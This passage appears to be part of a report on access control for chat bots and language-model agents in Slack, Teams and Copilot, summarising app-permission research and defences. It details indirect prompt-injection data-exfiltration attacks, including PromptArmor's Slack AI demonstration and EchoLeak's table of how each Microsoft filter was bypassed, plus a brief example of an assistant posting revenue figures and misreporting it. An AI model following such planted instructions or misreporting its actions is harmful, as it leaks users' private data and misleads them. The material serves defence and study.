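An audience can also grow quickly. Slack users can add up to 1,000 people to a channel at once (*Add people to a channel*), and administrators can choose channels that new employees join automatically. In Teams, the owner of a shared channel can share it with a whole team. When that team is large, Microsoft can send an app one notification of the change instead of thousands, and the app then has to fetch the member list again. The app could delete old answers that the new members should not see, but some members might read them first.

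When people add someone to a direct message, they choose how much of the earlier conversation to include, according to Slack's *Add people to a direct message*. A bot that took part in both the original conversation and the new one could repeat something they had deliberately left out.

### Exceptions to the condition

The audience condition is sometimes too strict. Payroll staff may discuss the date of the next pay run in #payroll, and nobody would mind if Guide told the whole company. Ana could announce the date herself. But Guide cannot use the permissions to separate harmless facts from confidential ones, since both appear in the same channel.

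Someone with access to the source could approve the disclosure. Slack requires apps to ask for confirmation before they share sensitive internal data with an external partner, but its guidance does not specify who should confirm. In the example, Ben's approval would provide no protection because he is the one asking for the information. Guide should ask a member of #payroll and show that person the proposed answer and the channel where it would appear.

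The condition can also be too weak. If Guide tells Ben that it found the answer in #payroll but cannot share it, it follows the rule by withholding the figure but still reveals that the private channel contains it. A source that everyone can read may still be unsafe to rely on, because any employee can write instructions for the bot in a public channel.

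## Security studies of third-party apps in Slack and Teams

Scopes, approval and channel membership protect a company only if the platform applies its own rules consistently. In 2022, two research teams published tests of this using apps they had written. Both found ways for an app to do more than its permissions appeared to allow. Slack has since changed some of this behavior but still documents some of it as normal.

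### The attacker's starting point

Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already persuaded one user to install a malicious app and accept every permission it requested. They also assumed that Slack, Microsoft and the other apps in the workspace had no programming errors to exploit. They then looked for ways the app could exceed the permissions that user had accepted, or affect people who had never installed it.

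The attacker could be an outsider or a curious colleague. In one of the researchers' examples, an administrator who wants to read private channels recommends a harmless-looking management app to all staff. The app can look genuine because anyone can copy the public manifest of a well-known one. In a later summary of the work, Chen and colleagues added the case of a legitimate app that an attacker compromises after it is installed.

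The researchers ran their tests in private workspaces with no other members and did not submit their apps to either store. Their results therefore show what the permission systems allowed, but not whether Slack's or Microsoft's reviewers would have caught the apps.

They traced the flaws to violations of two security principles, least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation means that a system checks every access against the rights of whoever is really making it.

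### One app triggering another in a user's name

Suppose Ana uses a Teams bot that is connected to her code repository, and she has also let a second app send messages for her. The second app has no access to the repository, but it can message the bot as Ana, and the bot then carries out the request with its own access. Chen and colleagues call this a delegation attack.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on several real products. The Teams app for Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, merged a proposed change into a repository after receiving a typed command. It asked for confirmation first but accepted a typed reply, so the malicious app could answer for the user. MailClark's Slack app emailed the researchers' text to people outside the company. Ziri, another Slack app, responded to an emoji reaction by reposting a tweet of the researchers' choice from the user's Twitter account.

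None of this required the user to be signed in to Slack or Teams at the time. The malicious app could also delete its messages, because permission to send messages included permission to delete them.

Chen and colleagues blame broad sending permissions. With `chat:write` on a Slack user token, or `Chat.ReadWrite` in Teams, an app can write to anyone the user can write to, including other apps' bots. Neither platform let the user restrict the recipients. An app that only shares files with a few colleagues can therefore also send commands to every bot that accepts them from its user.

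The bot that receives the message cannot easily prevent this. Teams did not distinguish messages typed by a person from messages sent by an app for that person. Slack made this distinction for messages but not for emoji reactions. Even if a bot can detect that software wrote the message, it cannot determine whether Ana wanted it written. Rejecting every message from software would also break useful products, because some users want apps to work together this way. Dokkio, for example, organizes files that Dropbox's app has shared in Slack.

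### Taking over a command or a link preview

All apps in a Slack workspace share one set of slash commands. If two apps register `/zoom`, Slack sends the command to whichever was installed more recently. Chen and colleagues also found that an app could rename its command after installation without a new consent screen or any notification.

As a demonstration, researchers built an imitation of Zoom's Slack app. When anyone in the workspace typed `/zoom`, Slack displayed a meeting that the person seemed to have started but that belonged to the researchers' Zoom account. This worked even if that person had not installed the app, because one colleague's installation affected everyone in the workspace.

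Slack still routes every shared command to the most recently installed app, according to *Implementing slash commands*, which advises developers to choose distinctive names. Collisions also happen without an attacker. In *Slack command conflicts*, the outage-management company incident.io warns customers that installing its app takes `/inc` and `/incident` away from any app already using them. Customers who want the old app to keep its command must reinstall that app afterwards.

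Teams had a similar flaw in link previews. An app can register a web domain and add a card with text, pictures or buttons when a user who has authorized the app posts a link to that domain. If two apps registered the same domain, Teams showed only the card from the app installed later, and that app could copy the other's name and icon. It is unclear whether Teams still behaves this way.

In 2022 Slack displayed the previews from all apps registered for a link's domain side by side. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, only the app installed first now receives the link, and an app has to be reinstalled before it can use a new domain. Slack therefore favors the older app for links and the newer one for commands. The rule for links is safer because a newly installed app cannot displace one that people already rely on.

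### Messages that leaked past the channel check

The third kind of flaw affected only Slack. Chen and colleagues found that some features let apps without the `groups:history` scope read the text of messages in private channels.

Link previews in Slack could expose private messages to apps that lacked permission to read them. If a link to a private message appeared in a user's personal space, where users can write notes to themselves, Slack added the message's text below the link. An app that could read the user's direct messages could read the added text too. Similarly, an app with permission to list messages marked with pins, stars or emoji reactions also received their contents. In each case, Slack checked whether the app could read the preview or the list, but not whether it could read the original message.

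A malicious app could combine these features with permission to act for Ana and follow everything written in #payroll. Its consent screen would not have mentioned reading private channels. The other four people in #payroll had never authorized the app and would not have seen it in the channel's member list.

Chen and colleagues say that Slack acknowledged this flaw, but they do not report a fix. Slack did replace stars with a feature called Later, as it announced in *Its later already for stars and reminders* (2023). Users can no longer see their stars, and apps do not receive newly saved items. But apps can still list stars, according to Slack's *stars.list method*, so the replacement may not have closed even this part of the leak.

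### How many apps were exposed

The researchers collected the listings of 2,460 Slack apps in April 2021 and 1,304 Teams apps that November. They could not see the apps' code, so they counted permissions and features:

| What Chen and colleagues counted | Slack | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that might obey another app's messages or actions | 1,493 (61%) | 427 (33%) |
| Apps with permission to trigger others in a user's name | 563 (23%) | not listed by the store |
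| Apps able to register slash commands | 1,266 (51%) | not possible |
| Apps able to add link previews that replace another app's | not possible | 77 (6%) |
| Apps able to read private messages without the scope for it | 11 (under 1%) | not possible |

The 61% is a worst-case estimate because it counts every Slack app that requested at least one read scope, assuming that each one reacts to activity in the workspace. Some of these apps may read messages without acting on them, or may already reject messages sent by software. If the researchers counted scopes such as `channels:read`, the total also includes apps that cannot read messages.

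The 33% figure for Teams is somewhat better supported, because those apps do accept typed commands. Chen and colleagues state in their summary that all 427 are vulnerable, but they tested only a few by hand, and a command that displays a help page is of no use to an attacker.

The 23% is the share of apps that had the necessary permissions, and the researchers did not accuse any of misuse. They could not calculate the same figure for Teams because its store did not show which delegated permissions an app would request.

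Actual collisions between apps are firmer evidence. In Slack's directory, 270 apps registered a command that another app also used. In Teams, 13 apps registered the same domain for previews as another app.

The message leak was the most serious privacy flaw. Very few published apps could have exploited it, but an attacker could write a new one with the right combination of permissions.

### Permissions that outlast the app

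Chen and colleagues found that removing a Teams app canceled the permissions in its manifest but not those in Entra. Suppose Ana lets a Teams app send chat messages for her and later uninstalls it. Teams removes the bot and the other features declared in the manifest. But the `Chat.ReadWrite` permission she granted through Microsoft Graph remains, because Microsoft ties it to her account, outside the Teams permission system. The app could therefore keep messaging her colleagues and other bots in her name.

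After an app is removed from Teams, an administrator still has to revoke its Graph permissions separately, but a user who sees the app disappear has no obvious reason to ask for this.

Slack had a narrower version of the problem. An app could schedule a message in a user's name, and Slack would send it even if someone had since uninstalled the app. The researchers regard this as a failure of complete mediation, because Slack did not check whether the app still had any rights before sending the message.

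Neither platform controls an app's connections to other services. If a user links a calendar app to their Google account, uninstalling the app from Slack might not disconnect it from Google.

### Tests on twelve platforms

Zha, Wang and colleagues, in *Hazard Integrated* (2022), looked for similar problems in 12 team chat services, including Slack, Teams, Discord, Zoom and Webex Teams. They found the services' own security rules too vague to test against, so they drew up four:

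- Apps should go through security vetting when someone installs or updates them, and the affected users should be notified.
- An app should have only the access it needs.
- The service should explain who can read sensitive data, such as whether administrators can read private messages.
- The service should warn users if a link leads somewhere other than its text suggests.

The researchers checked by hand how people install, update and configure apps, and found 25 violations. To test the methods that apps call while running, they wrote a program called TAPIS. It used each service's developer documentation to determine which requests had to come first, then tested whether one account's app could be used on another account's data.

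The 12 services offered 1,721 methods. The researchers needed to analyze only 712, partly because some services let only administrators install apps. TAPIS ran 536 of these and flagged 63. The researchers checked the flagged methods by hand, kept 30, and dismissed the rest as harmless, such as a method that lists a workspace's members. With the 25 earlier findings, this makes 55 issues. There may be others among the 176 methods that TAPIS could not run.

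The 55 issues vary widely in seriousness. In Slack, any member of a channel could use an app to end or alter a call that someone else had posted there, although Slack did not let members edit one another's messages. Eleven services let apps post links with misleading text. On four services, including Teams, an administrator's app could read private messages. This last finding is partly a disagreement about policy, because the Teams request that the researchers flagged fetches a channel's messages, and Microsoft openly offers tenant-wide permission for it.

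Zha and colleagues write in their introduction that on five of the 12 services, an ordinary member could by default install any app without the administrator knowing. They report more precisely in their detailed results that four services, including Slack, did not vet apps that members had built privately, and that five services (Slack, Cliq, Twist, Webex Teams and Flock) notified nobody of a new installation.

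Zha and colleagues also found that a Slack app could receive links from private channels that neither it nor its installer had joined. Slack had introduced this behavior deliberately. Previously, an app received only links posted in conversations it belonged to, and users found it hard to predict where previews would appear. Slack's *App unfurls everywhere* (2020) announced that apps would receive matching links from every kind of conversation, including direct messages.

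Slack still notifies an app when someone posts a link to a domain the app has registered, even in a channel the app hasn't joined. The app receives the web address and the IDs of the channel and the poster, but not the rest of the message. It can register at most five domains, and the installer sees them. However, if someone in #payroll posts a link on one of those domains to a document that anyone with the link can open, the app can read the document.

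### What users expected

Zha and colleagues ran an online survey in May 2021 to find out whether users shared their view of these issues. Of the 1,090 people who started it, only 187 gave valid answers. Most of the others did not finish, and many of those who did could not give a genuine workspace address. The valid respondents included 133 people with experience as administrators.

About 84% of respondents considered it a privacy violation for someone to read links from a channel they had not joined, and 89% objected to one member editing another's messages. About 75% did not want administrators to read their private messages, but 93% did not know whether administrators could do so by default. These figures probably overstate spontaneous concern, because the questions described access by an unauthorized party before asking whether respondents minded.

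Administrators' answers about their own practice are more useful. About 87% knew they could control app installation, but only 21% let only administrators install apps.

### Add-ons in Google Workspace

In *Beyond the Scope*, Wan, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the related rule that an add-on in a shared document should never be able to do more than the user who installed it. Their program tried Google Workspace methods from accounts with different roles, such as viewer and editor. After filtering out unnecessary cases, it tested 1,176 of 4,523 methods, and the researchers confirmed 41 as risky.

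In one test, the owner of a spreadsheet hid a column of salaries and stopped viewers from copying or downloading the file. A viewer could not unhide the column, but an add-on installed by that viewer could read the hidden values. Google enforced the add-on's scopes correctly, as it did in every test, but failed to apply the viewer's limits to the add-on.

Wan and colleagues put 17 of the 41 methods in this category. Another 21 let an add-on change who has access to a file without the administrator's knowledge, which is a risk but does not always mean the add-on exceeded its user's rights. They do not classify the remaining three. They also list Microsoft OneDrive as vulnerable, but all 41 methods come from Google Workspace.

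Teams follows the same rule for delegated permissions but not always for resource-specific consent (RSC).

### The trusted-workspace reply

Slack and Microsoft confirmed that the attacks found by Chen and colleagues worked. Slack acknowledged the message leak, but otherwise the companies did not regard the attacks as security vulnerabilities. They replied that a workspace is a trusted environment, that an attacker would first have to trick someone, and that administrators should manage installations properly.

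Six vendors confirmed eight of the 55 issues that Zha and colleagues reported. Vendors did not accept another 20 and had not responded about the remaining 27 by the time of publication. Slack paid Zha's group a bounty for reporting the command takeover, although it had told Chen's group that the same flaw did not qualify. Slack rejected the finding by Zha's group about links from private channels because it considered all members of a workspace trusted.

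The vendors' point about the starting assumption is reasonable. An app that Ana has allowed to write in her name can do a lot of damage without exploiting any design flaw, for example by asking Ben for a password. A company that reviews every app before installation also removes the easiest route for an attacker.

But the reply depends on administrators reviewing apps, which Slack's defaults do not require and most administrators in the survey did not do. Even careful administrators do not have enough information. An administrator who approved an app with a harmless command could not have known that the developer would rename the command. One who refused every app that requested the `groups:history` permission could still have allowed an app that read private channels.

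Trust in an app can also be misplaced without anyone in the company being tricked, as the theft of Drift's tokens from Salesloft showed. Companies also don't trust all members equally. Slack offers private channels and guest accounts because companies want to keep some information from some people in their workspace. Zha and colleagues point out that it is inconsistent to protect conversations in a private channel and then dismiss a leak from it on the grounds that every member is trusted.

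Chen and colleagues write that asking users to confirm every interaction between apps, and every clash of command names, would fix most of the problems, but they call this "undoubtedly a user-hostile solution". If users had to approve each file that one app passed to another, they would lose much of the benefit of connecting the apps, and they would probably start approving requests without reading them.

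Confirmation is more reasonable for the few actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. The Bitbucket app already asked for confirmation before merging code, but it wrongly accepted a typed answer. Neither Slack nor Teams lets apps click buttons for a user, so a button would have required a person. Ana would have to click only once per merge, but this approach relies on each developer to recognize which actions are dangerous.

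The platforms could also reduce the risk without asking users anything. The researchers suggest splitting the permission to send messages in a user's name into one scope for writing to people and another for writing to apps. A file-sharing app would then request only the first and could no longer send commands to Ana's other bots. For the message leak, they suggest that Slack check the original message's permissions before including its text in a preview. Separate scopes would not stop an app that has a legitimate reason to write to other bots, but they would make that ability visible to the person approving the app.

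## Language-model agents that use a person's access

Slack and Microsoft both let a language-model agent search a company's conversations with the access of the person who asks. The agent can use #payroll to answer Ana's question about raises, but not Ben's. Guide, the bot that belonged to both #general and #payroll, could show Ben the payroll messages. But an agent with Ana's access also reads text that other people wrote. Since 2024, security researchers have shown several times that such text can make an agent pass private data to an attacker.

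### A question through Slack's MCP server

On 17 February 2026 Slack released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol through which language-model agents call outside tools and data sources. The server offers tools for tasks such as searching messages or reading a thread, and the language model uses each tool's description to choose which one to call. According to the newsletter The AI Economy (2026), more than 50 of Slack's partners had built bots with the server and a related search service in the four months before the release.

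Suppose Ana uses an assistant called Finder, which runs outside Slack, and asks it what launch date the project team agreed on. Slack sets out what has to happen:

1. Finder's developer registers a Slack app and builds its ID into the assistant. Slack accepts only Marketplace apps and apps that a customer built for itself, so an unlisted commercial product cannot connect.
2. The company's administrator approves the app in the same way as any other.
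3. Ana authorizes Finder on a consent screen, and Slack issues a user token for her.
4. Ana types her question. The model chooses the search tool and writes a query, which Finder sends to Slack with Ana's token.
5. Slack searches the conversations that Ana can read and the token's scopes cover, then returns the matching messages.
6. The model reads the results. If one of them looks relevant but incomplete, the model can call another tool to fetch the rest of the thread. It then writes an answer.

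Slack checks Ana's rights in the fifth step, before any messages reach the model, so the model never has to decide who may see what. If Finder instead gave the model every message in the workspace and instructed it to keep some secret, Ben might find a prompt that made the model reveal them.

### How much access a general assistant needs

Slack lists the scopes that each tool requires. They add up quickly as an assistant becomes more capable:

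| What Finder should be able to do | Scopes it has to add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Search public channels | `search:read.public` | 1 |
| Search private channels and direct messages | `search:read.private`, `search:read.im`, `search:read.mpim` | 4 |
| Open whole channels and threads | `channels:history`, `groups:history`, `im:history`, `mpim:history` | 8 |
| Find and open files | `search:read.files`, `files:read` | 10 |
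| Send messages | `chat:write` | 11 |
| Use every tool on the list | 19 more, for tasks such as creating channels and editing shared documents | 30 |

The answer to Ana's question is in one thread in #project-x. No scope covers only that channel, so Finder needs permission to search all her private channels, including #payroll. With the history scopes, it can also read every direct message colleagues have sent her.

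`chat:write` is just as broad. On Ana's token, it lets Finder send messages wherever she can, including to other apps' bots, which Chen and colleagues showed could be dangerous. Adding a scope later means sending every user through the consent screen again, so developers also have a reason to request most of these scopes at the start.

### Which tokens can search

The MCP server's search tools run on Slack's Real-time Search API, which apps can also call directly. Slack announced with the February release that it had replaced the API's single `search:read` scope with four, one for each kind of conversation.

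An app can use a bot token to search public channels, files and the list of users, but only when a person has just contacted the bot. When someone mentions the bot or sends it a direct message, Slack gives the app an "action token", which the app must include in the search request. A bot therefore cannot use this service to search the workspace unprompted, for example overnight.

An app that uses a user token doesn't need an action token. It can also search private channels and direct messages if an administrator installed it with those scopes and the user has consented. Finder runs outside Slack, so it always needs a user token.

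The results also depend on where the person asks, according to Slack:

| Where Ana asks | What the search can return |
|---|---|
| A public channel | messages from public channels |
| A private channel or group direct message | messages from that conversation and from public channels |
| A channel shared with another organization | messages from that channel |
| An assistant outside Slack | everything she can read, within the scopes she has approved |

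With these rules, Slack enforces part of the audience condition, which requires that everyone who sees an answer could already read its sources. If Ana asks in #general about raises, the search returns nothing from #payroll, even though she belongs to that channel.

Finder's answers can still expose messages to people who don't have access to them. When Ana asks a question in #project-x, the results can include messages from #general, which the contractor cannot read. Slack bars guests such as the contractor from using AI apps, but the contractor would still see an answer posted in the channel. If Ana asks Finder outside Slack and then tells it to post the answer in #project-x, the answer may include information from any of her private conversations.

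### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's counterpart is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office products. Copilot works within the user's permissions. When the user asks a question, it searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph and gives that material to a language model with the question. The material can come from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

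Copilot's access to the mailbox matters for security because anyone who knows Ana's address can email her text that Copilot may then read. To get text into Slack's search results, an attacker generally needs an account, a shared channel or an employee who pastes the text in.

### The case for using a person's access

Slack argues that an agent of this kind adds no new access. Hernandez (2026), in *Building Context-Aware Slack Agents with MCP Server and Real-time Search (RTS) API*, writes that Slack's existing OAuth model ensures that "every action respects the user's access level". A company using Slack doesn't need to write separate rules for the agent, because it has already decided who belongs in channels such as #payroll. If it changes who belongs, the agent's access changes too.

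Limiting an agent to the asker's access rights works well for everyday use. Most people who ask about pay raises are curious colleagues, and such an agent gives them only what they could have looked up themselves.

An assistant that uses a person's existing access adds no new permissions, but it can show them files they would not have found on their own. Suppose a manager once shared a salary file with all staff by mistake. An employee could have opened it at any time but had no reason to look for it. An assistant that searches by meaning may return it the first time the employee asks what people in their job earn.

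The design also gives each task far more access than it needs. Ana's judgment keeps her from opening #payroll to look up a launch date, but her permissions don't include that limit. Finder searches everything she can access at once and gives the model any matches. If one of those messages contains instructions, Ana would probably find them odd, but the model may follow them.

### The Slack AI attack of 2024

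In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, demonstrated this on Slack AI, Slack's feature for answering questions about a workspace. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack.

The victim in the demonstration had stored an API key, which works like a password for software, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker belonged to the same workspace but had no access to that channel. The attacker created a public channel, which nobody else joined, and posted instructions for the model there.

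When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search found both messages because both mentioned it. The model then followed the instructions in the attacker's message and displayed a false error with a link for signing in again, which had the key in its URL. If the victim clicked the link, the browser would send the key to the attacker's server.

Slack advises developers to show the sources of an answer so people can check it. In this test, the answer cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In a second test, the model displayed a link to a fake sign-in page and did cite the attacker's channel.

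PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members could search all public channels by design. Slack was right about search, but the problem PromptArmor had reported was that a public message could control what happened to a private one. Willison (2024) concluded in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that Slack did not yet understand "the nature and severity of this problem".

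PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. The next day Slack (2024) said that the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. The conditions were narrow, since the attacker needed an account in the workspace and the victim had to click. However, Slack AI had begun using uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could hide instructions in a document and wait for an employee to upload it, but it had not tested this.

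### Links that leak without a click

Many chat services automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview with its title and a picture. This is called unfurling, and it can let an attack that relies on a link work without the victim clicking it. Johann Rehberger warned of this in 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, on the security blog Embrace The Red.

If a manipulated agent posts a link to an attacker's server with a secret in the address, Slack's server requests that address to build the preview. The attacker's server records the secret before anyone reads the message.

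PromptArmor later set up a website where people could test their own agents for this leak and described it in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* reports that the combination most often affected was Microsoft Teams with agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool. Slack with the bot from the coding tool Cursor also ranked high, while Anthropic's Claude in Slack was less vulnerable.

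This ranking is weak evidence about which product is safest. Volunteers chose what to test and reported which agent they had used, so a popular combination could rank first only because more people tried it. The test does show that agents in both Slack and Teams have leaked data through previews.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the security startup Aim Security reported a more serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They called it EchoLeak, and Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. The attack worked if the victim later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, even if they had never opened it.

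A short email on one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with headings on common office topics, such as leave of absence, and repeated their instructions under each heading. They expected Copilot's search to split the email into pieces that together would match many different questions.

The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information it had been given and to include it in the address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer would send the data. Microsoft had several defenses against this, which Reddy and Gujral also describe in their case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Ravia, who led the work at Aim, explains how the researchers passed each one:

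| Microsoft's defense | How the email got past it |
|---|---|
| A filter that looks for instructions aimed at the model | The researchers worded the instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned AI. |
| Removal of links to outside websites | They used a less common way of writing a link, which Microsoft's software did not recognize. |
| A browser rule that allows images only from approved sites | They used an approved Teams address that would fetch an outside page on request. |
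| References to the sources of an answer | The email told its reader never to mention it. |

The attack could expose only what Copilot had in the current conversation, such as earlier questions and the documents it had just retrieved, rather than the whole mailbox. But the attacker didn't need to know what the victim was working on, because the model picked out the sensitive parts.

Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

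### Two further leaks in 2026

Microsoft closed those routes, but researchers kept finding others. In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, an attack on Copilot's search page that did need one click. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft address with a question already filled in. Copilot treated the question as an instruction, searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address.

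Microsoft's software was designed to turn the image into harmless text once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before then. The request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, an approved site, which then fetched the attacker's page. Even a leaked subject line can matter, because many services put sign-in codes there. Varonis notes that Copilot works with all the user's Graph permissions, so the attacker in effect inherits them. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it.

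*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click attacks, which the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed on 3 December 2026. Each begins with an email that Copilot retrieves when the victim asks a legitimate question. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed.

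Microsoft patched the flaws behind the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real victims. Cato's researchers still judged that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

PromptArmor, Aim, Varonis and Cato all sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming conclusions. None describes an attack on a real customer. Still, Slack and Microsoft patched what these companies reported, and the same kind of leak has appeared in Copilot three times in under two years.

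### Why the permission checks don't help

In the Slack AI attack, every step that Slack could check was legitimate:

| Step | Does a permission forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker posts in a public channel | No, any member may do so. |
| The victim's search returns the attacker's message | No, any member may read it. |
| The same search returns the victim's private message | No, it is the victim's own channel. |
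| Slack AI shows the answer to the victim | No, the victim may read both sources. |
| The victim's browser opens the link | No, Slack's permissions do not cover requests to other websites. |

A narrower scope would have prevented the attack only by excluding the victim's private messages from the search. Channel membership kept the attacker out of the private channel, as intended, but the attacker did not need to be a member for the attack to work.

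Only the victim saw the answer, so the attack meets even the audience condition unless the attacker's server counts as part of the audience. A developer who relies on the condition therefore has to apply it to every web address the answer could cause a computer to request, as well as to every channel where the answer appears.

Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for the underlying fault, in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to an old problem in operating systems, in which a program with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for it. Scopes and membership control which text reaches the model, but after that the permission system does not prevent text in an outsider's email from directing what the model does with text from #payroll.

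The attacks need access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, a combination that Willison (2025), in his note on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the leak, and each of the main defenses is meant to weaken at least one.

### Narrower searches

The simplest way to protect private conversations is to give the agent no access to them. If Finder has only `search:read.public`, no instruction can make it reveal messages from #payroll. But it also cannot answer Ana's original question, because the launch date is in #project-x. Public channels are still closed to people outside the company, and an outsider whose text reaches Finder could try to extract what the company's 100 employees discuss there.

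Ana could consent to searches of private channels but not direct messages, which would protect some of her conversations. For some questions, an app inside Slack is a better compromise. If she asks in #project-x, Slack's search can use that channel and public channels but not #payroll. She would have to know roughly where the answer is before asking, and she could not search two private channels at once.

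Slack also warns administrators about installing a search app in several workspaces if one of them contains data that the app should not reach. A company can put its most sensitive work in a separate workspace without the app, but the people who need that work will then find it harder to search.

### Drafts and confirmation

An agent that can send messages may do damage even if it leaks nothing to a website. It could post payroll figures in #project-x or send a command to another bot in Ana's name. Slack's MCP server has a tool that drafts a message and shows a preview in the assistant, so Ana can read the text before she sends it. Sending and scheduling messages require `chat:write`, so a developer who wants Ana to send every message herself can leave that scope out.

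The drawback is that Finder can no longer do anything while Ana is away. Asking for confirmation has the same drawback, and users may also approve carelessly. Slack recommends that apps let users confirm before messaging a person or channel found by a search, but its own worked example omits this step. In the example, a user asks an assistant to "send a query" to a thread about reporting. The assistant instead posts revenue and customer figures there, then tells the user that it has sent the report.

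Neither drafts nor confirmation would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot sent no message. The data leaked when the browser displayed the answer. A confirmation screen that loads images or previews has the same weakness.

### Link controls

Developers of Slack apps can turn off previews for each message by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false`, as Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Few people would miss the previews on an assistant's replies. Developers should hard-code these settings, because a model that can change them might follow an instruction to turn previews back on. Turning off previews prevents only the automatic leak, since people can still click the link.

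PromptArmor wants chat services to offer the setting for individual channels, which would let a company protect a channel without checking each agent's code.

A stricter app removes every outside link and image from the agent's answers. That would prevent most of the leaks described here, but research and customer support assistants often need to give people links. Allowing only approved sites is less restrictive, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak both went through approved Microsoft sites that fetched other addresses, so an administrator would have to know how every site on the list behaves. Varonis also advises developers to clean each part of an answer before the browser displays it, rather than waiting until the answer is complete.

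### Separating untrusted text from private data

Filters are meant to detect malicious text before the model reads it. They are convenient because users notice no difference, but EchoLeak's email escaped detection by reading like ordinary instructions to an employee. Ravia says that developers don't have enough good examples of real attacks to train such filters. Filters are also hard to use in an office, where colleagues send one another instructions all day.

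A firmer approach keeps the two kinds of text apart. An agent could summarize outside email without access to internal files, or search internal files without reading outside email. If an email contained a hostile instruction, the agent reading it would have no private data to leak. The same reasoning applies to other tools. Slack warns developers to think carefully before connecting an agent to its MCP server and other MCP servers at the same time. One of the other servers could bring in hostile text, and another could let the agent send the contents of Slack messages elsewhere.

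Trusted and untrusted content are hard to separate inside Slack. The contractor writes in #project-x, staff paste customers' emails there, and search results can include channels shared with other companies. Even a colleague's message is untrusted if the colleague is the attacker, as in PromptArmor's demonstration. Limiting trust to the user would leave Finder with only Ana's own messages.

In a channel shared with another organization, Slack does limit search results to messages from that channel. Suppose a client asks in such a channel when the product will launch, and Ana asks an app to draft a reply. The client's message can't make the app retrieve messages from #payroll, but the app also can't look up the launch date in #project-x, so Ana has to find it herself.

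## Agents with service accounts set by Slack channel

An assistant that answers one person in private can use that person's access. In a shared channel, it is less clear whose access an agent should use. Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix a billing fault, Ben replies in the thread with a different plan, and the agent finishes the work overnight. If the agent uses Ana's access throughout, Ben can use it to reach files that only she may open. If it switches to Ben's access when he replies, it may lose access to the code it was repairing.

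Anthropic avoids the choice in Claude Tag, an agent that people call in Slack by writing `@Claude`. An administrator gives Claude its own service account, which belongs to software and not to a person, in each outside system it should use. The channel where someone asks determines which of those accounts Claude can use. (Microsoft's accounts for agents follow different rules.)

Anthropic announced Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 in *Introducing Claude Tag*, and the product was still in beta in December. It replaced an earlier Claude app for Slack in which each person linked their own Claude account.

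Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for moving agents from users' permissions to service accounts. Agents now schedule their own work and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off, and when several people direct one agent, no single person's permissions are always right. The second reason is stronger. A user token can work while its owner is asleep, so overnight tasks don't by themselves require a service account, although tasks that rely on an employee's token would stop if that employee left the company.

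### One request from start to finish

By default, Claude does not answer in a channel that includes a guest, so it would stay silent in #project-x while the contractor is there. Suppose the company instead creates a private channel called #launch for a few employees, including Ana and Ben, and a member adds Claude. Ben asks it how many customers signed up last week. Anthropic describes what follows:

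1. Claude Tag checks whether Ben may use it. By default, anyone in the channel can, even without a Claude account.
2. Anthropic starts a sandbox for the thread, an isolated environment where the model can read files and run code.
3. The model needs figures from the company's data warehouse, a database for analysis. Its request has to leave the sandbox through Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against the rules for #launch.
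4. Agent Proxy takes the warehouse key from a separate store and attaches it to the request.
5. The warehouse recognizes Claude's service account and returns the figures.
6. Claude posts the answer in the thread under its own name.

The model never receives the key, so a malicious message in #launch cannot make the model reveal it. But the message could still make the model run a query, and Agent Proxy would attach the key. Administrators can limit a key to certain web addresses and kinds of request, such as allowing reads but not deletes. Anthropic points out that these limits don't control which records a request returns. If Claude should read only two folders in Google Drive, the administrator has to share only those two with Claude's account.

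Agent Proxy also blocks requests to any address the company has not allowed, apart from a default list of sites for software developers. This makes it harder for a manipulated model to send data to an attacker's server. The block doesn't cover GitHub traffic, which goes through a separate proxy, or web searches, which run on Anthropic's servers. It also can't stop a reader from opening a bad link in the model's answer.

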